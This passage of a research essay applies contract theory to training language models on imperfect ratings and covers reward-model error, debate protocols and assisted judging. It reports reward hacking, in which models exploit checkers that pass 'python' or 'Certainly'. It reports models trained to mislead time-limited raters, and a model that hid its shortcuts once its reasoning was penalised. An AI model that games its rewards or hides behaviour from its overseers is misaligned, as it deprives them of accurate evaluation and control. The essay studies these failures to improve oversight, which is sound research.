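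Holmström's principal already knows the error rates, but a developer has to measure them on answers of known quality. El Mansouri and colleagues' bound implies that about 22,000 good answers and 22,000 bad ones are enough to estimate a J of 0.2 to within 10%, with 95% confidence. The correction also assumes that the rater has one error rate for all good answers and one for all bad ones, so it does not remove a bias towards confident prose.

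Some training methods also divide each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the correction and makes the shrinkage depend on how hard the prompt is. If a tenth of the model's answers are right and p = 0.6, the update falls to about 12% of its proper size instead of 20%.

### What further signals are for

A developer can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward for an answer to the prompt. Suppose a policy gives two answers to an easy question equally often, and they deserve scores of 9 and 8. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the better answer, the log-probability gradient is ½ for the better answer and −½ for the worse one. The updates are then 4.5 and −4. Their average of ¼ is in the right direction, but the developer needs more than 1,100 samples before that average is twice its standard error. Subtracting a baseline of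 8.5 leaves scores of ½ and −½, and both updates become ¼.

Like the competitors' results in Holmström's salesman example, the baseline removes luck that the agent could not control. Developers often use the average score of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. Information about the rater can help too. If she grades more harshly late in the day, the time of day alone is no evidence about the answer, but it changes what a low grade means, so Holmström would also call it informative.

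A signal that depends on the answer can change the average update. For example, if raters overrate long answers, the developer can subtract an estimate of the length bonus from the ratings. This brings training closer to the true objective if the estimate is right, but further from it if the estimate is wrong. In training, then, a further signal is valuable if the developer can use it to reduce the variance of the updates or to bring their average closer to the true objective.

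Holmström's reasoning about small bets still applies in this version. Suppose one unbiased rating has an error variance of 1, and a second, independent one has a variance of 4. Averaging them equally raises the variance to 1.25, which is worse than using the first rating alone, but giving the second a weight of one fifth lowers it to 0.8. Any unbiased, independent rating helps if its weight is small enough, though the gain may not be worth what the rating costs.

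### Incentive strength without a bonus

The drift penalty and the length of training together serve much of the function of a bonus rate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a fixed penalty, a noisy grader produces a worse policy than a perfect one, though still a better policy than the starting model. Under the basic training objective, suppose a model is initially right 20% of the time and the penalty β is 0.5. With a perfect rater, it ends up right 65% of the time. With a rater who is right 60% of the time, it ends up right 27% of the time, however many ratings the developer buys. Lowering β to 0.1 restores the 65%. A developer who leaves the penalty unchanged could therefore blame the rater for a loss that comes partly from weak incentives.

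Lowering β also strengthens the effect of any bias, as does longer training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly make only a few passes over the prompts, because true quality can start to fall while the reward model's score is still rising. Because a policy changes gradually, whereas a translator responds to his whole bonus at once, the developer can stop training while the rating is still doing more good than harm.

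### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues also found that a reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy poorly. Accuracy measures how often the reward model puts two answers in the right order, but the size of the update depends on how far apart it scores the answers the policy is likely to give. Such a model could score all the likely answers almost alike, with large gaps only for answers the policy hardly ever gives. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold fall in variance raises this lower bound tenfold.

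They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong reward model's scores to stand in for true quality. They trained five weaker reward models and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. With all scores on a common scale, the sixth model had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, while one of the weaker models ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. True quality rose much more slowly in training with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training with a weaker reward model improved true quality more than training with the true scores did, though the gains levelled off sooner.

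Across these runs, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the deliberately squeezed scores, and the runs used only a handful of reward models. Accuracy still mattered in tests with other language models, where the reward model with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and did not raise true quality the most.

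The squeezed scores contain the same information as the true ones, so Holmström's principal could correct for the squeezing by stretching the gaps when she sets pay. A training algorithm uses the numbers it receives, so a developer has to consider the gaps between scores as well as the information the scores contain.

### When contract reasoning returns

Once training is over, a model that reads about its payoffs can respond to them without its parameters changing. Contract theory may describe such a model better than it describes training. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics and law of agency to AI agents that carry out tasks for people. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the approach to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, and argues that economists already have terms for the main forms of scheming.

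*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether models follow such incentives, using a game based on Holmström's theory of teams. Each of two agents has a set of options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35 or give up that reward and lose a further amount k to learn its partner's unsafe option. It can then post a warning.

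To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded only if the tested model made the query. The model's payoff from success equalled its share of the team's reward, so a self-interested agent should make the query only if its share exceeds 0.35 + k, although the query benefits the pair even below that point. Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine values of k. Three models switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. The table shows how often they made the query when it would lower their net payoff by 0.05, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05.

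| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 made the query more than half the time at every setting. When asked, both identified the better-paid action every time, so they had not misunderstood the payoffs. Fable made the query in 98% of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so, and its stated reasons sometimes put protecting the partner first. Opus made the query in 46% of such cases but only 15% of the time when the loss was 0.05, so it must have been more willing in some cases where it stood to lose more, which self-interest cannot explain. Fable behaved differently in the full game with no scripted partner, where its query rate fell from 56% when queries were free to 6% when they cost 0.15.

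Malenfant then optimised the models' instructions to raise the game's score, by having each model review its scored attempts and propose better instructions. Muse's rate of team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its use of queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The most attractive option in the game had always been the unsafe one, and the new instructions told Muse to choose the next best. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when he reversed it. The optimisation had selected for something that merely accompanied reward, as Turner's account would predict. Malenfant then scored instructions on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that no fixed rule could win them all. Muse and Opus learned to make the query and pass on the warning, and kept doing so when the pattern changed.

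## Whether rating errors average out or are exploited: the training experiments

The views first disagree about what training does with a rater's mistakes. If Holmström's reasoning carries over to training, mistakes only add noise, which more ratings or longer training will overcome. Multitask theory predicts that the model will learn to produce more of whatever raters overrate. Since 2025, researchers have tested both predictions by training models on rewards with known errors, usually in mathematics or programming, where an exact check shows what the model actually learned.

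Most of this evidence comes from small open models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. Of the 46 that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models exceed 32 billion parameters. More capable models may find checker mistakes that these miss.

### Random errors

The main runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* train Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using three to six random seeds per setting. Each prompt has a fixed probability of having all the test verdicts on its answers reversed.

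| Chance of reversal | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.487 |
| 50% | 0.599 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| None | 0.900 |

Verdicts with 50% errors carry no information, but the score still rose because the model could learn the format: an answer without a properly marked block of code always lost a quarter of a point. The fairest baseline for the verdicts is therefore the score at 50% errors, 0.599, although the runs at that setting varied widely. Relative to that baseline, verdicts with 30% errors gave 93% of the improvement from perfect verdicts, and verdicts with 40% errors gave 72%. The experiment supports Holmström's view, and it compares poor ratings with both no training and useless ratings.

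The pattern of the errors mattered too. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when the errors reversed all of a prompt's verdicts together, and 0.864 (from only two runs) when they occurred separately for each answer. Training compares a prompt's answers with one another, so reversing all the verdicts reverses the whole comparison. If that happens 10% of the time, the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Separate errors can instead scramble the ranking of a prompt's answers.

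Experiments in mathematics gave similar results. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B answered 4.8% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, correctly before training. It reached 72.0% after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after clean training. With rewards reversed on 50% of questions, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J, the share of good answers passed minus the share of bad ones passed, was still 0.4.

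In the experiments on Python tasks in *Rate or Fate?*, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as its theory predicts. In that theory, learning speed is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a model can learn at different speeds from two checkers with the same J. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time, and the checker fails 60% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. J is then 0.3 and the ratio is about 0.85. Swapping the two error rates leaves J unchanged but lowers the ratio to about 0.63, because most answers are wrong and their rewards are now noisy. In the experiments with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

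Random errors can still greatly reduce performance when the amount of training is fixed. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, which used a drift penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, the errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi suspect that part of this loss came from leaving out clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the policy. Economists who doubt that every informative signal is worth using would expect losses like these when training time is scarce.

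### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The average update from a random reward is zero, so it should not have improved the model. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on newer contest problems.

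Shao and colleagues' explanation was that clipping favours answers the model is already likely to give. Qwen often reasons in a style that resembles computer code, which happens to suit these problems, and training on random rewards made that style more common.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word or nearly so, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen's performance above the best of 16 attempts before this training, but random and incorrect rewards brought little or no stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular network layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall.

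Leakage may not explain all of the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains on data that its authors believe Qwen had never seen, and in models from other families. It argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well the model already suits the task. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for agreeing with its own most common answer raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8 to 69.4, but the method generalised poorly to logic puzzles.

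Whichever explanation is right, an improvement over the untrained model doesn't prove that the ratings helped. A fair test also needs a model trained the same way on rewards unrelated to quality.

### Wrong answer keys

Unlike a random reversal, a wrong answer key fails every right answer to a question and passes the wrong answer it contains, so J is negative on that question.

Shao and colleagues had also reported large gains from training on entirely wrong keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those keys and excluded 16.4% as not reliably wrong, since many were right answers in another form. Trained on the remaining keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with clean training, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. When the keys were random numbers,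 it scored below the untrained model.

The model trained on wrong keys still beat the untrained model when each had a single attempt per problem. With several attempts each, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model. Training on the wrong keys had made its answers more consistent but had not enabled it to solve more problems.

Surprisingly, this model did not collapse, although J was negative throughout. Perhaps each wrong key applied to only one problem, so the model could not learn a general habit that would earn the reward on others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also finds that Qwen models improve on new problems when nearly all the keys are wrong, whereas Llama models earn high rewards in training and then generalise worse.

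Zhu and Kang also tested ordinary human error. They sampled 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on corrected ones. The mistakes therefore reduced accuracy, but comparing two sets of labels cannot show whether the flawed labels were worse than none.

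### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals and built specific mistakes into an otherwise perfect checker. The table shows how often the trained models were right on new problems.

| Checker's mistake | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
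|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No mistakes | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers with a certain formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

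The results with random mistakes and with the formatting mistake, which the models learned to avoid, support Holmström's view. The models stopped learning from the checkers that passed near misses or the word "Certainly" once almost every answer earned full marks. Even so, both models did better with these checkers than with no training. Part of that gain came from less random answers, since the untrained models scored 53.3% and 28.3% when sampled less randomly.

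Only the "python" checker did worse than no rating at all. A model that mentions Python writes something like a program and then makes up the program's output, while a model that begins with "Certainly" goes on to do the sum properly.

Egashira and colleagues measured this with a phrase's conditional advantage, the average amount by which a perfect checker scores answers containing the phrase above other answers to the same question. They then trained a separate OLMo model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a checker that passed any answer containing that phrase. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers and had an advantage of 0.27. The model trained on it reached 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but had an advantage of −0.13, and its model fell to 2% because it kept repeating the instructions. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative advantage but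 appeared in only 5.9% of answers. Its model dropped the phrase and reached 89%.

A rating error does the most harm when the model already behaves badly fairly often. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", and the faulty checker did it no harm, as Turner's account of training predicts.

Training can go worse with a checker that makes fewer mistakes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it passed only those on one side of the correct answer. Results were worse with this stricter checker, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low.

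Making the mistake unreliable did help. When "python" earned a pass only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. A trick that works half the time earns an average reward of about 0.5, while a well-trained model earns over 0.8 by answering correctly.

Occasional use of the perfect checker also helped, as expected on the view that favours selective checking. Using it on every tenth step was enough to rescue most of the stalled training, but the "python" case needed it on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct sums. The faulty checker then gave every answer the same reward, so the models learned only from the perfect one.

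### Judges with mistakes of their own

In those studies, experimenters chose the rating errors instead of using the errors real judges make. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the literature that the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find and repeatedly exploit them.

Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet when a checker's verdicts were randomly reversed until it was only 60% accurate, Qwen models still learned most of what they learned from clean training. The tasks and models differ, so these accuracy levels are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

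The failures are often crude. One judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

Models do not always learn to exploit a loophole. In one study, programming tests that let some wrong programs through raised the score during training by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps of training, perhaps because no simple habit gets a wrong program past such tests.

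A weak judge can also be better than nothing. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the programming tests were replaced by a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy reached 0.871 with the larger of the two models tried as judge. With the smaller one, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. That is still well above the untrained model's 0.487, so in this single run the ratings helped, but further training on them after the peak did harm.

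The best support for multitask theory comes from experiments with rubrics. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a weak judge applied medical rubrics during training. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But when other judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Training with the strong judge had improved what the rubric listed, apparently at the expense of what it left out. This is one of the few direct comparisons between partial rating and no rating, though models judged which answers were better.

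### Raters with little time

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the early test with people. Their raters had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Some judged answers to questions about long passages, and others judged computer programs. The same kind of rater assessed the model before and after ordinary training from feedback, and the researchers compared the verdicts with the known correct answers.

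Training made the models' answers more convincing but not more often correct. The rate at which raters approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. The trained models picked or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

This experiment does compare rated training with the starting model. Training on the ratings neither improved nor reduced accuracy, but it weakened oversight, because a user with little time could now catch fewer mistakes. Lang and colleagues' theorem describes this pattern as a rise in overestimation.

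Later measurements with model judges suggest the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, conducted outside training, in which a judge with no answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. Since the judge passed the other 83%, its J on the stronger models is positive only if it passed more than 83% of their right answers. An unchanged judge could therefore stop being useful for training as the policy improves.

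In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. By its account, shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore did not mean that the model took fewer shortcuts, and Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This supports the view that partial evaluation can make behaviour worse, although the case involved one added penalty and not rating as a whole.

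### How far to optimise

The amount of training determines how much of a rating's error ends up in the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. They treated the large model's score as true quality.

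Let d be the square root of the policy's distance from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the change in true quality followed

d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. When the policy simply produced many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the change followed d × (α − βd).

Both curves start at zero with the untrained model, so their height shows the gain or loss from using ratings at each strength of incentive. Quality rises, peaks, then falls. If the reinforcement learning curve holds at large enough distances, the gain disappears when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, or about 7.4 times the peak distance. Picking the best of many answers loses its gain at four times its peak distance. A partial rating can therefore be worth using but do harm if the incentive is too strong, as in multitask theory when the bonus is too large.

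The simulated raters in this experiment had no bias, because their opinion defined true quality. All the error came from the smaller models, which imitated the raters imperfectly. More comparisons reduced this error and raised the peak in true quality. Such errors are systematic for the policy being trained, but a developer can correct them with more ratings, at least if those ratings cover the answers that the policy has begun to produce.

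Newer studies find that measured and true reward also diverge with other kinds of grader. The divergence began after about 250 training steps with a logic checker and about 450 with a judge trained specifically for the task. With a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. Some researchers tried to measure true quality with a stronger judge, but Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the policy's answers fooled that judge too.

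### Why more ratings cure only one kind of error

If 101 raters vote independently on an answer and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if fluent mistakes mislead the raters so that each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to reach the verdict that each rater already leans towards, whether or not it is correct.

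Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the case between these extremes, in which judges share part of their error. If n judges each have an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

σ² × (1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

The first term vanishes as the panel grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited panel is worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading models were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 under this formula.

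The remaining error matters more when a policy searches for high scores. If it draws K answers and the panel picks its favourite, Afrin and Shihab prove that the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, where v is the variance of the average error. This assumes that very large errors are rare and leaves aside any generosity that applies equally to all answers to a prompt. The table gives the limit for 1,000 answers when σ is 1.

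| Judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 |

For a search of this kind, √(ln K) is close to Gao and colleagues' d, so the limit grows roughly in line with their measure of optimisation. But the limit doesn't explain why quality eventually falls. If errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality, picking from more answers still improves the expected quality of the winner, but more slowly than it would without errors. Quality falls only if the errors are worse than this, for example if they are occasionally huge or favour bad answers.

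A developer also can't find a shared error by studying the scores. If every judge gives confident answers an extra half point, those answers may be half a point better, or all the judges may overrate them. The scores and the amount of disagreement are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the cases apart takes an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. A single outside measure is not quite enough, because its own random errors look just like an error the judges share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact test and a judge from elsewhere, can separate them.

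This limits a popular remedy, trusting a reward less when the graders disagree about it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports that a method of this type cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small simulated environments. The method assumes that large errors come with large uncertainty, an assumption that fails when all the raters confidently make the same mistake.

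Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how many ratings it takes to overcome a bias. On a share α of prompts, raters lean towards one answer by a margin ε, and the developer does not know whether they lean towards the better answer or the worse. Let γ be the value at stake. The paper's theorem is that after n ratings, some developer's expected loss is still at least

(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

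where κ is 4ε × atanh(2ε), a measure of how much each relevant rating reveals. If α is 5% and ε is 0.1, this guaranteed loss has fallen by 98% after 1,000 ratings. Taken at face value, the formula allows more ratings to solve the problem, which is the opposite of what the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*, promises.

But the set-up supports a stronger conclusion than the formula. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and raters choose A 60% of the time. Either A is better and they lean the right way, or B is better and they lean the wrong way. Both cases produce the same ratings, so however many the developer buys, it cannot tell which case it is in and would lose at least γ/2 in one of them. The derivation misses this because it assumes the developer can see whether each rating favoured the better answer.

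Gaikwad proposes a tool that flags the affected prompts. It doesn't show whether the raters lean the right way on those prompts, but a thorough audit does. If the lean has the same direction on all the affected prompts, as it does in the model, one correct audit of such a prompt is enough to tell. Random audits would reach an affected prompt after 20 attempts on average when α is 5%.

Holmström's principal would know which way the raters lean, so she could learn from a 60–40 split in either direction. A developer has to get that knowledge from another source and cannot get it by collecting more of the same ratings.

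### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would use real raters with limited time, on work whose quality the experimenters can measure exactly but the raters cannot. Long programs with hidden tests would do, if they were written after the model's training data ended. The raters would judge some qualities, such as whether the program appears to work, and ignore others that the experimenters can still measure, such as security. Starting from the same model, the experimenters would compare seven treatments:

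- no further training
- training on rewards for format alone
- training on the limited ratings
- training on ten times as many limited ratings
- training on exact verdicts with random errors, at the raters' own error rates for good and bad programs
- training on the limited ratings plus thorough audits of a random 5% of programs
- training on exact verdicts.

They would repeat the comparison at several strengths of optimisation and with models of different families and abilities.

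Limited ratings help if training on them produces higher total quality than format training does, counting the qualities that nobody rated. If it produces lower total quality even at weak optimisation, multitask theory is right about the danger. If it does so only at strong optimisation, the developer's mistake is making the incentive too strong, rather than using the ratings at all.

The treatment with random errors isolates the effect of bias because it keeps the raters' error rates but makes their mistakes independent of the program's features. If it does no better than the real ratings, the raters' errors are acting like noise, and buying ten times as many ratings should help. If it does much better, the model is exploiting errors that the raters share. The audits should then help more than the extra ratings, and comparing the two at equal cost would show whether an overseer with a fixed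 budget should check more answers or check a few more carefully.

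## Whether assistance gives limited raters a usable signal

A rater who is right 60% of the time may do better with help. A developer can show her another model's criticisms of an answer, split the answer into parts she can check, have two models argue in front of her, or replace her with a model. Under Holmström's principle, each of these is worth using if it adds information about the answer. But multitask theory implies that a helper rewarded for persuading the rater may learn to exploit her mistakes instead of correcting them.

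### What help does to a rating

Assistance works by raising J, the share of good answers a rater passes minus the share of bad ones. Suppose she passes 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, so J is 0.3. If a second model then critiques each answer, and she still passes 90% of good answers but only 50% of bad ones, J rises to 0.4. The number of ratings needed in training grows roughly with 1/J², so she needs to supply about 44% fewer. The gain disappears if the critic also invents faults that make her reject another 10% of the good answers.

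*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although some critiques described problems that did not exist. In the same experiments, larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were harder to criticise.

Splitting a task turns one judgement that is too hard for the rater into several easier ones. But the rater can miss inconsistencies between the parts, such as different units in the two halves of a manual. Debate adds an opponent who gains by finding the fault, so the rater needs to check only the part in dispute. An AI rater replaces the person instead of helping her, and J then depends on the AI rater's own mistakes.

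### How a judge comes to check one step

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to judge work they could not check in full. Suppose Alice, a model, reports the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and Bob, another model, says it is wrong. They can narrow the dispute by halves:

1. Alice states what the calculation looked like after step 512.
2. Bob says which half contains a mistake.
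3. Alice states what the calculation looked like in the middle of that half, and Bob again chooses a half.
4. After ten choices only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

If Alice's result is wrong, an honest Bob always wins. Both sides agree on the starting point, so if her midpoint is wrong, there is a mistake in the first half, and if it is right, the mistake is in the second. Bob can therefore always choose a half that starts correctly and ends wrongly, and repeating this choice leads to a single step that does the same. If Alice is honest and her result is right, every step she shows is correct, so there is no mistake for Bob to find.

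In another version, Alice writes out every step and Bob names the place where he sees a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much the judge then has to read. If a calculation has about a million steps, each combining two bits into one, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob named and 3 bits to check it. Their model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

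The original proposal had the same weakness, because an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed it for a narrower class of problems. If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computing time of order T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

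This theorem assumes that people could check the full argument given enough time, and that the debaters can predict what people would say about each step. These judgements may be uncertain. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one as flawed. She estimates a 3/4 probability that a rater would agree. If Bob objects, raters examine that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

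The standard for "close enough" is very strict, because small errors can add up over a long argument. Even when the conclusion shifts no more than the raters' answers do, the protocol requires the judge to check Alice's figure to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million ratings. That number does not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol's constants are presumably better suited to the proof than to practical use.

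The theorem also treats human judgement as the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens if raters are wrong about some kinds of question. A dishonest Alice could put her mistake in a step that raters misjudge, and Bob would gain nothing by pointing to it. Debate therefore reduces how much the judge has to examine without correcting her bias.

### When nobody can find the mistake

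Halving also assumes that an honest Bob can locate the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her claims is false. But finding which one would require factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. Bob has to guess, and he usually loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose in early experiments with debate as well as in theory.

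The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter form of debate but changes Bob's task. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller parts until a human judgement settles the last one. Alice earns a reward only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error.

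Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts. One part is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a one-in-four chance of being false. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 1/4. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to 1/16. She therefore earns very little from an argument whose flaw she cannot find herself.

According to the theorem, Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice, but this depends on how many parts she splits a claim into. The bound on his effort contains the factor q × 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten, so the debaters must split claims into very few parts at a time.

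The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken before the majority changed, which gives a ρ of 4. The current version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

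Alice's guaranteed average reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split the claim. They can halve a 128-step proof seven times, with ρ equal to 2 at each split, so the guarantee is 1/256. For a proof with a million steps, it is about 1/2,000,000, while the outcome of a single debate can change the reward by as much as 1. The theorem shows that honesty is the better strategy, but an agent might need an enormous number of training debates to learn this.

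### Judges with and without help

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model answered each question and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, acting as the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares the judge's score in these debates with its score when it had only the first model's defence. The score weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

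| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and its rejection rate for right answers stayed about the same, so J rose by roughly 7 to 10 points. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

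The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had a critique to read. Help can therefore replace a rater's effort instead of adding to it. Five pairings are too few to show that this pattern holds generally, but a developer can test both conditions before using critiques.

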